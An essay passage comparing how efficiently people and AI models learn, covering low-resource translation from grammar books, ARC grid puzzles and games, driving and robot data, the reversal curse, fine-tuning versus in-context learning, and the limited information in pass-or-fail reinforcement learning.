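The examples alone worked nearly as well as the whole book, though they make up less than a fifth of it. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation network on the examples, and it almost matched Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang. They conclude that models make little use of grammatical explanations when translating.

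The human score is also open to doubt. Each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences, and the linguist could have learned from earlier test sentences while translating later ones. In the Gemini evaluation, the same person rated both the model's translations and their own.

This criticism is about what the models learned from, and it doesn't show that they learned less efficiently. If most of Gemini's limited ability came from the examples, it learned that much from about 18,000 words. The criticism matters more for whether models can learn from being told a rule, as students do.

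Shaw and colleagues tested whether a person gets more out of a grammar book than a language model does. They chose Kanuri, a language spoken by nearly ten million people in central Africa but with little text online. They scanned a 1981 grammar that had never been digitised, so GPT-4.1 can't have read it in training. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 English sentences, glossing each one, looking up the words, and finding the relevant sections of the grammar. The linguist scored 19.3 chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the whole book and 19.2 with only the example sentences and a dictionary.

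Neither the linguist nor the model came close to native speakers. On a scale where 100 means a translation was judged as accurate in meaning as a native speaker's, the linguist scored 27 and the model with examples scored 29. Kanuri speakers rated both even lower for fluency. The grammar book may therefore be hard for anyone to learn from, although one linguist is not enough to establish that. The linguist could look things up at any time, so this comparison depends less on memory than the experiment with 300-millisecond images.

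Models can also learn to use such materials better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a model of four billion weights dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in its prompt, and rewarded it for good translations of other languages. Its score on Kalamang, which was not among the training languages, rose from 26 to 35 chrF. Training it to copy correct translations instead raised the score only to 29 and made it worse at four other unfamiliar languages. The rewarded model got better at using reference material, which resembles the outer loop of meta-learning. A trained linguist has also practised this skill for years.

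### Puzzles made of coloured grids

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well people and machines learn new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve objects, number and simple geometry, which Chollet chose because he thought they were close to what people know innately.

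Current models solve almost all of these puzzles. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Models from Google and Anthropic also reached 98.5% on the original. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Other researchers found that people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people, but that doesn't show how the average person would score.

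The models had more chance to practise than people did, because Chollet published 800 of the original puzzles and developers can generate more like them. The rule in a hidden puzzle may be new even to a model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles, but most people in these tests had seen few or none. The scores show that models now learn such rules from as few pairs as people do, but not that they would have done so without practice on this kind of puzzle.

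Earlier scores may have overstated people's reasoning ability. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that ARC favours human vision. A person sees at once that some squares form a cross, but struggles when the same grid appears as a list of numbers. On three sets of similar puzzles, the researchers had a model describe each picture separately in words before looking for a rule. This greatly improved its results, and about 80% of the failures they inspected came from misreading the pictures.

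Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* by training an image network from random weights on ARC data alone. After further training on each new puzzle's example pairs, the network scored 60.4% on the original set, close to the human average. Like BPL, it needed no web-scale pretraining because its design suited the task.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 simpler puzzles and asked for the written rule behind each answer as well as a grid. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, solved 77% when given the grids as numbers, but at most 29% when given pictures.

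When o3 was given the puzzles as numbers, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, which required removing the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from the numbers.

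Newer models also have trouble using a rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model can state a puzzle's rule, recognise grids that follow it, make new examples, edit grids and run the rule backwards. Omniglot similarly tested more than classification. On the original ARC training puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the correct grid 89% of the time but passed all five other tests on only 58% of puzzles. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 84% and 47%. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, and stronger ones have appeared since.

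## Who learns a new game or physical skill with less practice?

Learners have to produce their own examples by trying things when they take up a new game or learn to drive, whereas a coloured-grid puzzle provides the examples. A learner who already knows what is worth trying therefore needs less practice.

### Games with the familiar cues removed

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a short game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The instructions mentioned none of this. The researchers then changed the pictures but kept the layout and rules, and recruited 120 new people for each version.

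| Change to the pictures | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects look like something else (spikes and enemies as coins and ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures hide the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
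| All these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Hiding everything made people about 11 times slower, and their movements became almost random. The true effect is probably larger, because many people gave up before finishing, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. The players also still knew some things about the game, such as that objects fall down and the left arrow moves the character left. Turning the original game on its side, or reversing its controls, raised the time to about three minutes.

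The cues that infants learn to use early seemed to matter most to adults. Hiding the objects or their similarities slowed adults more than hiding what the objects were. Babies have a basic notion of an object by two months and group things by similarity a few months later, but they recognise particular objects quickly only towards the age of two. The pattern fits either an inherited prior or one that a child learns very early.

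The game was too hard for the reinforcement-learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to compare people with a program. People finished it with about 3,000 action inputs, or 6,500 after the researchers replaced the familiar pictures. The program, which had a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about four million with either set of pictures. The new pictures cut the gap from around 1,300 times to around 600. If hiding every cue made people 11 times slower in this game too, the program would still need over 100 times as many inputs as they did. Some of the remaining gap must come from knowledge the players kept, and some from the weakness of a 2017 program, but the experiment can't show how much, if any, comes from a better way of learning.

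Prior knowledge can also lower a player's score. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers hid rewards in the empty space around them. People assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with objects and goals

If priors explain most of the human advantage, a program with those priors should learn about as fast as people do. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a program, EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games.

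EMPA assumes that a game's objects belong to a few classes, that something happens when members of two classes touch, and that certain events win or lose the game. With ten classes, this still allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 games. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the rules that best explain its observations. It brings together objects from classes it hasn't yet observed touching, because those collisions reveal the most about the rules. Then it simulates the game under its best estimate of the rules and searches for a way to win.

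The researchers scored each player as follows:

learning efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA scored between a tenth of and ten times the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a successor to the DQN network that played Frostbite, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when a network like DDQN is still pressing buttons at random.

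EMPA isn't a neural network, and commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether it is evidence about networks. It shows that a learner with the right assumptions can match people on these games without any special human way of learning. But EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to see. Its designers also wrote its hypotheses in the same language that defines the games, so the correct rules were always among the candidates. As with the mushroom forager's three families, the prior was correct because someone who knew the answer supplied it. The result doesn't show whether a network can learn such a prior from data.

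### Practising in imagination

A network can also learn with less practice by building a world model that predicts the results of its actions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the network then uses real experience mainly to improve the model and does most of its trial and error inside it. Learning without a world model can take a very large amount of play. According to the LessWrong post, the StarCraft program AlphaStar studied about 18 years of human games and then played 13,300 years of games against itself.

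In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a world model on 26 Atari games, starting from random weights for each game. One part of the network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called a state. A second part predicts the next state and reward for any action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward is still to come.

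Before each move, the program tries out several actions in the world model and follows the most promising ones further. It values an imagined path of H steps at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

Each r is a predicted reward, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and V(s_H) is the estimated value of the state where the path ends. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the action that the search selected. The program also searches again from stored moves with its improved model, so it can learn from the same move several times.

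The standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions, with each action repeated for four frames, which is a little under two hours of play at 60 frames a second. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) states that the human reference player gets the same amount of practice. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. That is unusually good for this test, as *NASDAQ* (2026) reports medians of 0.29 to 0.49 for five other methods.

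The network began with random weights, so its lifetime count and its skill-only count are both two hours. On those 15 games, it used far less total experience than the human player, who had been alive for decades. During those decades, though, the player also learned everything else they could do.

EfficientZero V2 failed badly in some of the other 11 games. It scored nothing in Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. In Private Eye, a detective game with few and distant rewards, it scored 100 against the human player's 69,571. A world model can't help much until the learner has come across a reward to predict. In Frostbite, the network reached about a quarter of the human score. It still learned far faster than the improved version of DQN, which took 116 hours to reach 19% of the human score.

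People may explore better because they recognise a road or a detective and can guess the goal of the game. Rewarding a network for reaching unfamiliar situations can partly make up for its lack of this knowledge. According to the LessWrong post, Agent57, which had such a reward, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, though it wasn't limited to two hours of play.

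According to the LessWrong post, Dreamer 4 (2025) built a world model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of hired players, then practised only inside that model. It was the first program to find diamonds in the real game after learning only from recordings, and it did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. To learn most of how actions change the game, it needed the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. People usually find a diamond long before their 2,500th hour of play. But those hours were everything the network had ever seen, and they amount to less than half a year of a person's waking life.

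### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes has long objected that imagined practice is still practice. His example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that people mostly stop paying attention to their senses while replaying or imagining something, so imagination replaces some of their experience instead of adding to it.

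Sample efficiency counts only data, so two hours is the correct figure for EfficientZero V2. It is also the figure that matters when a robot could break during practice. But Byrnes's objection is relevant to whether the brain has a better way of learning. In a set of simulated movement tasks, the program simulates 32 states before each action. The Atari test allows 15 decisions a second, so a player doing the same would have to imagine 480 states a second, which nobody does consciously. A commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible. If he is right, people learn more from each real move than the network would without its millions of simulated ones.

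### Unfamiliar games, scored by actions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, measures how many actions a player needs in games it has never seen. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, which object to control or how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, which anyone can practise on, and 110 that the organisers keep back for testing.

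The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 115%. The human figure is a little better than the median for people playing the game for the first time. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more in the total.

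The best models have now reached the human standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But several smaller models released that autumn scored below 6%.

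Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026) credits the higher score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's 100% also relied on the second setup.

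That criticism is less serious when the comparison is with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that people don't. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made a similar distinction after an earlier dispute over an OpenAI score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

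Byrnes's objection applies here too, because the score counts only actions in the game and not thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. People and Astra can both think for as long as they like between moves, but the score doesn't measure how much thinking either needed.

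Astra seems to do in its prompt some of what designers built into EMPA. ARC Prize found that it wrote each game's rules as short logical statements, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. Using code also helps smaller systems. ARC Prize gave its June 2026 prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running programs. By December, according to Faisal, Tufa Labs had won the main competition with 72.6%, using a system that runs without an internet connection.

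*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained models with networks that start from random weights on 12 games of the kind EMPA plays. Thirty-two people had learned these games in a brain scanner. Eight open-weight language models received the colours and positions of the objects as text, with some general hints about such games. Their weights didn't change during play.

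The language models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Most were closer to the human pattern than EMPA was, even without EMPA's list of possible rules. DDQN and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more steps. EfficientZero V2 had beaten people on many Atari games, where quick reactions earn points, but it did badly in games where a player first has to work out the rules.

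The comparison of speed leaves out levels that a player never won. The models won between 11% and 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people. After beating a level once, people took a median of 32 steps to beat it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some of the smaller models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one.

In unfamiliar turn-based games, the best pretrained models need no more actions than people do. Pretraining appears to give them the kind of prior that Tsividis and colleagues had to write by hand. But the models have still trained on trillions of tokens, and none of these games requires fast reactions or a body.

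### Twenty hours at the wheel

Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He adds that even counting the 16 years before that, people use at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo has needed for its driverless taxis or Tesla for its driving system, which a person has to supervise.

According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the system switched on. The table converts these distances to hours at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours by age 16.

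| Fleet | Miles | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 93,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 200 million | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 10 billion | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel's claim holds for Tesla's miles but not for Waymo's real-world miles, where the gap is less than two orders of magnitude. Waymo's cars would have to average about two miles an hour for the gap to reach three orders of magnitude. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds 33 million hours of driving, or 360 times the hours the teenager has been awake. Patel's claim about Waymo therefore depends on whether simulated miles count as practice.

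None of these totals measures how much data the systems needed. Waymo's cars could already drive themselves when they covered those 200 million miles. Most miles are also uneventful, and a company can discard nearly all of them before training. Estimating sample efficiency would require training the same system on less and less data until its driving got worse.

Teenagers and driverless cars also have to reach different levels of skill. A teenager only has to pass a test, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, but a driverless car has to be safer than the people it replaces. In the forager's formula, reducing the error rate to a tenth takes about ten times the data. Checking that the crash rate is low, which no one requires of a teenager, also takes a lot of driving. A company needs about 30 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% sure that its cars have fewer than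 one per 10 million miles.

Roads also suit people, much as languages suit children. Engineers designed lanes, signs and traffic lights for human eyes and habits, so a new driver usually guesses correctly what a sign means.

The car's computer also limits the size of the network. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The post argues that such a small network needs more data to make up for its size. If so, part of the gap comes from the car's limited memory and not from what networks in general can learn.

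### Byrnes's test

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, so he proposes a comparison that gives both learners the same experience. Any general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done it by now, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

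The LessWrong post accepts that some ideas are still missing but doubts that the method would be easier, partly because the network would be too big for a car. It gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That network would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is much less than a teenager's waking life but almost 600 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's test. Even on this hopeful estimate, the network would need less experience than a person only if the person's earlier life is counted, and far more if only driving practice is counted.

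Nobody has reported running the test, so Byrnes's conclusion rests on what companies have chosen to build. They had good reasons for those choices, since they already had fleets collecting data and needed a product that fits in a car. Still, his test would show better than the fleet totals whether networks lack something, because a head start in experience couldn't explain the result.

### Robots

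Patel makes a similar argument about robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but in June 2026 Patel judged that these still weren't enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. A person can do useful work through the same machine, so its motors and joints can't be the only obstacle.

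But the person has practiced with their own hands all their life. One million hours of demonstrations is about 11 times the waking life of a 16-year-old, and five million is about 54 times. On these figures, the gap is far smaller than the one in language. The gap would be larger if the robots had to match the person's skill, because the person can do things that the robots can't.

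## Why do trained models need so many examples to change their weights?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong post that supplied the driving figures, describes learning to drive as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. But language models are pretrained too. If pretraining does for them what evolution and childhood do for people, a pretrained model should need about as few examples to learn a new skill as an educated adult does.

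Patel's best reply to the evolution defence is that even trained models need far more examples than human adults to learn a new skill. An adult who can already program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies use at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

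These are the amounts companies use, and as with driverless cars, the minimum could be much lower. Companies also want reliable professional work, which nobody expects from an adult who has just finished a course. But the pattern also appears outside commercial training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that good results from fine-tuning often take hundreds to thousands of examples.

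The same models can learn from much less data when it is in their prompt. With one grammar book in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang about as well as a linguist did. So the need for many examples seems to come from changing the weights.

### Context and weights

When a model reads a prompt, each layer computes numbers for every token and keeps them in memory, where attention heads can look them up later. The weights stay the same, and the numbers disappear when the session ends. During training, the model computes similar numbers, but the training program uses them only to work out how to adjust the weights, so anything the model keeps from the text has to be in those adjustments.

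Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares how much storage a model uses for each token in its prompt and for each token in its training data. In Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, each prompt token takes up 320 kilobytes. The weights hold about 1.1 × 10^12 bits, or 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens. A prompt token therefore gets 35 million times as much storage as a training token.

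This helps explain why a model can quote its prompt exactly but not most of its training text. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning on one new document works badly, since all 70 billion weights are then available to store a few thousand tokens. The timing of the question is more relevant. If the document is in the prompt, the model can use the question to find the sentence that answers it. Training on the document only makes its words more likely in the order they appeared, and the model no longer has the text to search when someone asks a question.

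### Exposures per fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much networks remember by training them on invented biographies, each giving six attributes of a person, such as a birth date and an employer. When the networks saw every fact 1,000 times, mostly in varied wording, they stored about two bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored about one.

The networks needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to fill to capacity, but they had already stored half as much after 100. The result therefore doesn't show that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn a fact, though other papers sometimes cite it as evidence for that. When seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful information than they did without the irrelevant text. Putting a special token in front of the useful text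 reduced that loss to a factor of two.

Results on real text are similar. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on five billion tokens of Wikipedia and estimated how often each fact appeared by counting sentences that mentioned both of the things it connects. The models correctly answered 26–33% of questions about facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79–89% of questions about more common facts. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of mentions. The curve fitted to the best model rises from 12% for a fact with no recorded mentions to 34% after ten and 49% after 100.

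### Facts a model has stored but can't use

A model can also memorise a fact without being able to answer questions about it. In an earlier study in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a network on biographies of invented people, with one biography per person in fixed wording. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The network could recite the biographies of the people in the second half, but it answered almost none of the questions about them correctly. Training on several differently worded biographies per person largely solved the problem.

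The researchers found out why by examining the network's internal signals. The network linked a person's attributes to their name when it was trained on varied biographies of that person, but with only one biography it spread the information over the surrounding words, so the name alone wasn't enough to retrieve it. Varying the biographies of only some people also helped the network retrieve facts about everyone else. A network can therefore learn a better way to store facts, and a model trained on the varied text of the web may already have partly learned to do so.

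The order in which training sentences state a fact also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as this one does, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did, and the right name was no more likely than a random one. The model doesn't have this problem if the sentence is in the prompt.

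People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet. But someone who remembers reading that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can usually say who composed it.

The curse depends on the training data and isn't a fixed limit of these networks. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes it to the order of words in training, not to a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. Training on both orders largely removed it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got a similar benefit by also training on text with its words reversed. They explain that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order.

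An even smaller change can help. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information, to the training data. A model with a billion weights then got 50% of reversed questions right, up from almost none.

### Turning one text into many

Lampinen and colleagues directly compared the two ways of learning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. When asked questions that reversed the facts about Berglund's invented celebrities, the model answered almost perfectly with the facts in its prompt, but almost never correctly after fine-tuning.

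The gap was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. For example, "gruds" might be a type of "abme", and abmes might be "rony". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, but neither method did well when the only fact given about a category was which larger group it belonged to.

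The researchers then had the model read the training set in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. Fine-tuning on both this text and the original worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and sometimes better. The original facts had been sufficient, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't taught the model what followed from them. These experiments used only one model, and the nonsense words may have made the prompt harder for it to use.

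*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) applied a similar idea to 265 real articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every original one. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the new text can state the link between A and C.

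| What Llama 3 8B had to work with | Correct answers to four-choice questions about the texts |
|---|---|
| Its original training only | 39.5% |
| Further training on the 455 million new tokens | 56.2% |
| Original training, with relevant passages in the prompt | 60.4% |

Further training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, adds that training on repeated paraphrases improved the model more slowly than training on text about connections. GPT-4 could answer 51% of the questions without seeing the texts, so what it wrote may include some of its own knowledge, although it was instructed to keep to the source.

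Rewriting reduces the data a model needs from outside, but the model still has to process hundreds of times as much text as the source contains. As with practice in a world model, it is unclear whether to count what a learner generates for itself. Students also write notes and explain things in their own words, but they don't produce 350 words of notes for every word they read.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

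Reinforcement learning gives even less feedback. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and the only feedback is whether each attempt passed. The most information an attempt can provide, on average, is

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits

A model that almost always fails learns little from another failure, because the result was nearly certain. It would learn more from a success, but it rarely succeeds.

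In GRPO, a common method for training language models, the model makes several attempts at a task. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts get the same reward, none is above average, so the reward gives no direction for changing the weights. The last column shows how often this happens with eight attempts.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts get the same result |
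|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 99% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits of information from each token early in pretraining and about three later on. At the later rate, a 10,000-token document could provide 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a reinforcement learning task provides at most one bit if the reward is only pass or fail.

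Models need so many attempts at hard tasks partly because a pass-or-fail reward shows only whether an attempt succeeded. People learn more from a failure because they can see which step went wrong or have a teacher explain it. A model can also read an error message in its context, but that doesn't add any information to the reward.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Training on a single problem can improve a model a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36.0% to as much as 73.6%, the same score that training on 1,209 problems gave. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics often improved results in other branches too.

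The model made 1,024 attempts at its one problem in every training step. Its score on other problems kept rising long after it had mastered this one, and it didn't overfit until after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. So the result looks extremely sample-efficient when counting problems but extremely inefficient when counting attempts.

The model may also have learned little mathematics. Before training, it could already do every step of the sail problem except the final cube root, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong. Rewarding the model only for more varied output, not for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27 points. Wang and colleagues also found that much of the gain from some problems came from fixing the format of the answers. They see their results as support for the view that training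 brought out considerable reasoning ability the model already had.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning can work with very little information because all of it concerns success at the task. Pretraining provides far more information, but most of it is irrelevant to any particular task. This could explain why large gains sometimes appear within ten training steps, and why training a model to copy its own successful attempts works less well, even though copying gives feedback on every token. The essay calls this explanation speculative and acknowledges that reinforcement learning works only when the model is already close to being able to do the task, so it couldn't teach a language from scratch.

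Reinforcement learning can create new abilities. AlphaZero used it to learn board games from random weights, though that took 40 million games. The difference between teaching an ability and bringing out an existing one may also be a matter of degree. If training raises a model's success rate from 1% to 90%, the model had some ability before, but hardly enough to be useful.

This weakens Patel's comparison somewhat. An adult programmer who starts another language already has most of the necessary skills, and a model can also improve quickly when it starts with most of the skills it needs. A fair comparison would start with a person and a model that perform equally well before practice, then count how many attempts each takes to improve. Nobody has reported such a comparison for the professional skills Patel has in mind.

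### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People may not learn everything quickly in their "weights" either. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records individual experiences quickly. The cortex changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common.

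The theory drew on a problem with artificial networks, which often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new in a burst. Mixing the new examples with old ones prevents much of this loss. McClelland and his co-authors suggested that the hippocampus does something similar by replaying recent experiences to the cortex, especially during sleep, so that the cortex can learn them gradually.

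Henry Molaison, who lost much of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953, kept most of his older knowledge but could form hardly any lasting new memories of facts or events. In rats, hippocampal cells that fire together during exploration tend to fire together again during sleep. If this replay trains the cortex, the cortex may learn from a single experience many times. Counting only outside examples leaves out these repetitions, just as it leaves out DQN's replays of stored frames.

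The cortex can sometimes learn quickly, however. In a 2007 experiment by Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and others, rats spent weeks learning which flavour of food belonged to which place in an arena. They could then learn a new pair in one trial, and still remembered it after their hippocampus was removed two days later. Their existing knowledge seems to have let the cortex take in a related fact quickly. A pretrained model also has a great deal of knowledge, yet fine-tuning it on a new fact often works badly, so this experiment is better evidence for Patel's side than the basic theory is.

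Like the hippocampus, a prompt stores a single experience immediately. But the hippocampus does this by changing synapses, and its memories can last for weeks or longer, whereas a prompt's contents are lost when the session ends. In another 2025 paper, Lampinen, McClelland and others argued that models need something like this lasting memory of particular experiences. Networks generalised better on several tests, including reversals, when the right past experience was brought back into their context. The researchers had ensured that retrieval always found the right experience, which a real system would have to find for itself.

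### Moving context into weights

Researchers have recently tried several ways to get what a model learns in context into its weights. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT used reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own study notes, rewarding notes that made later fine-tuning more effective. After fine-tuning on a passage and its notes, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without the passage in its context, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But when it learned a series of passages this way, it began to forget the earlier ones.

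Another method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of a model, one with the record of a long session in its context and one without. The second copy works on the task, and training adjusts it to predict each next token as the first copy does. Patel points out that this gives feedback on every token and doesn't need a task with a checkable answer. It also avoids training the model to memorise the whole transcript. The feedback becomes less useful once the second copy has made a mistake, because the first copy would never have been in that position.

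Patel also describes a more speculative method, "dreaming", in which a model would build simulations of its work and practise in them between sessions. He says that current products that keep learning from their users learn one skill and apply it for everyone. Cursor, a programming tool, uses over 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits people accept. One person's sessions provide far too little data for this kind of training.

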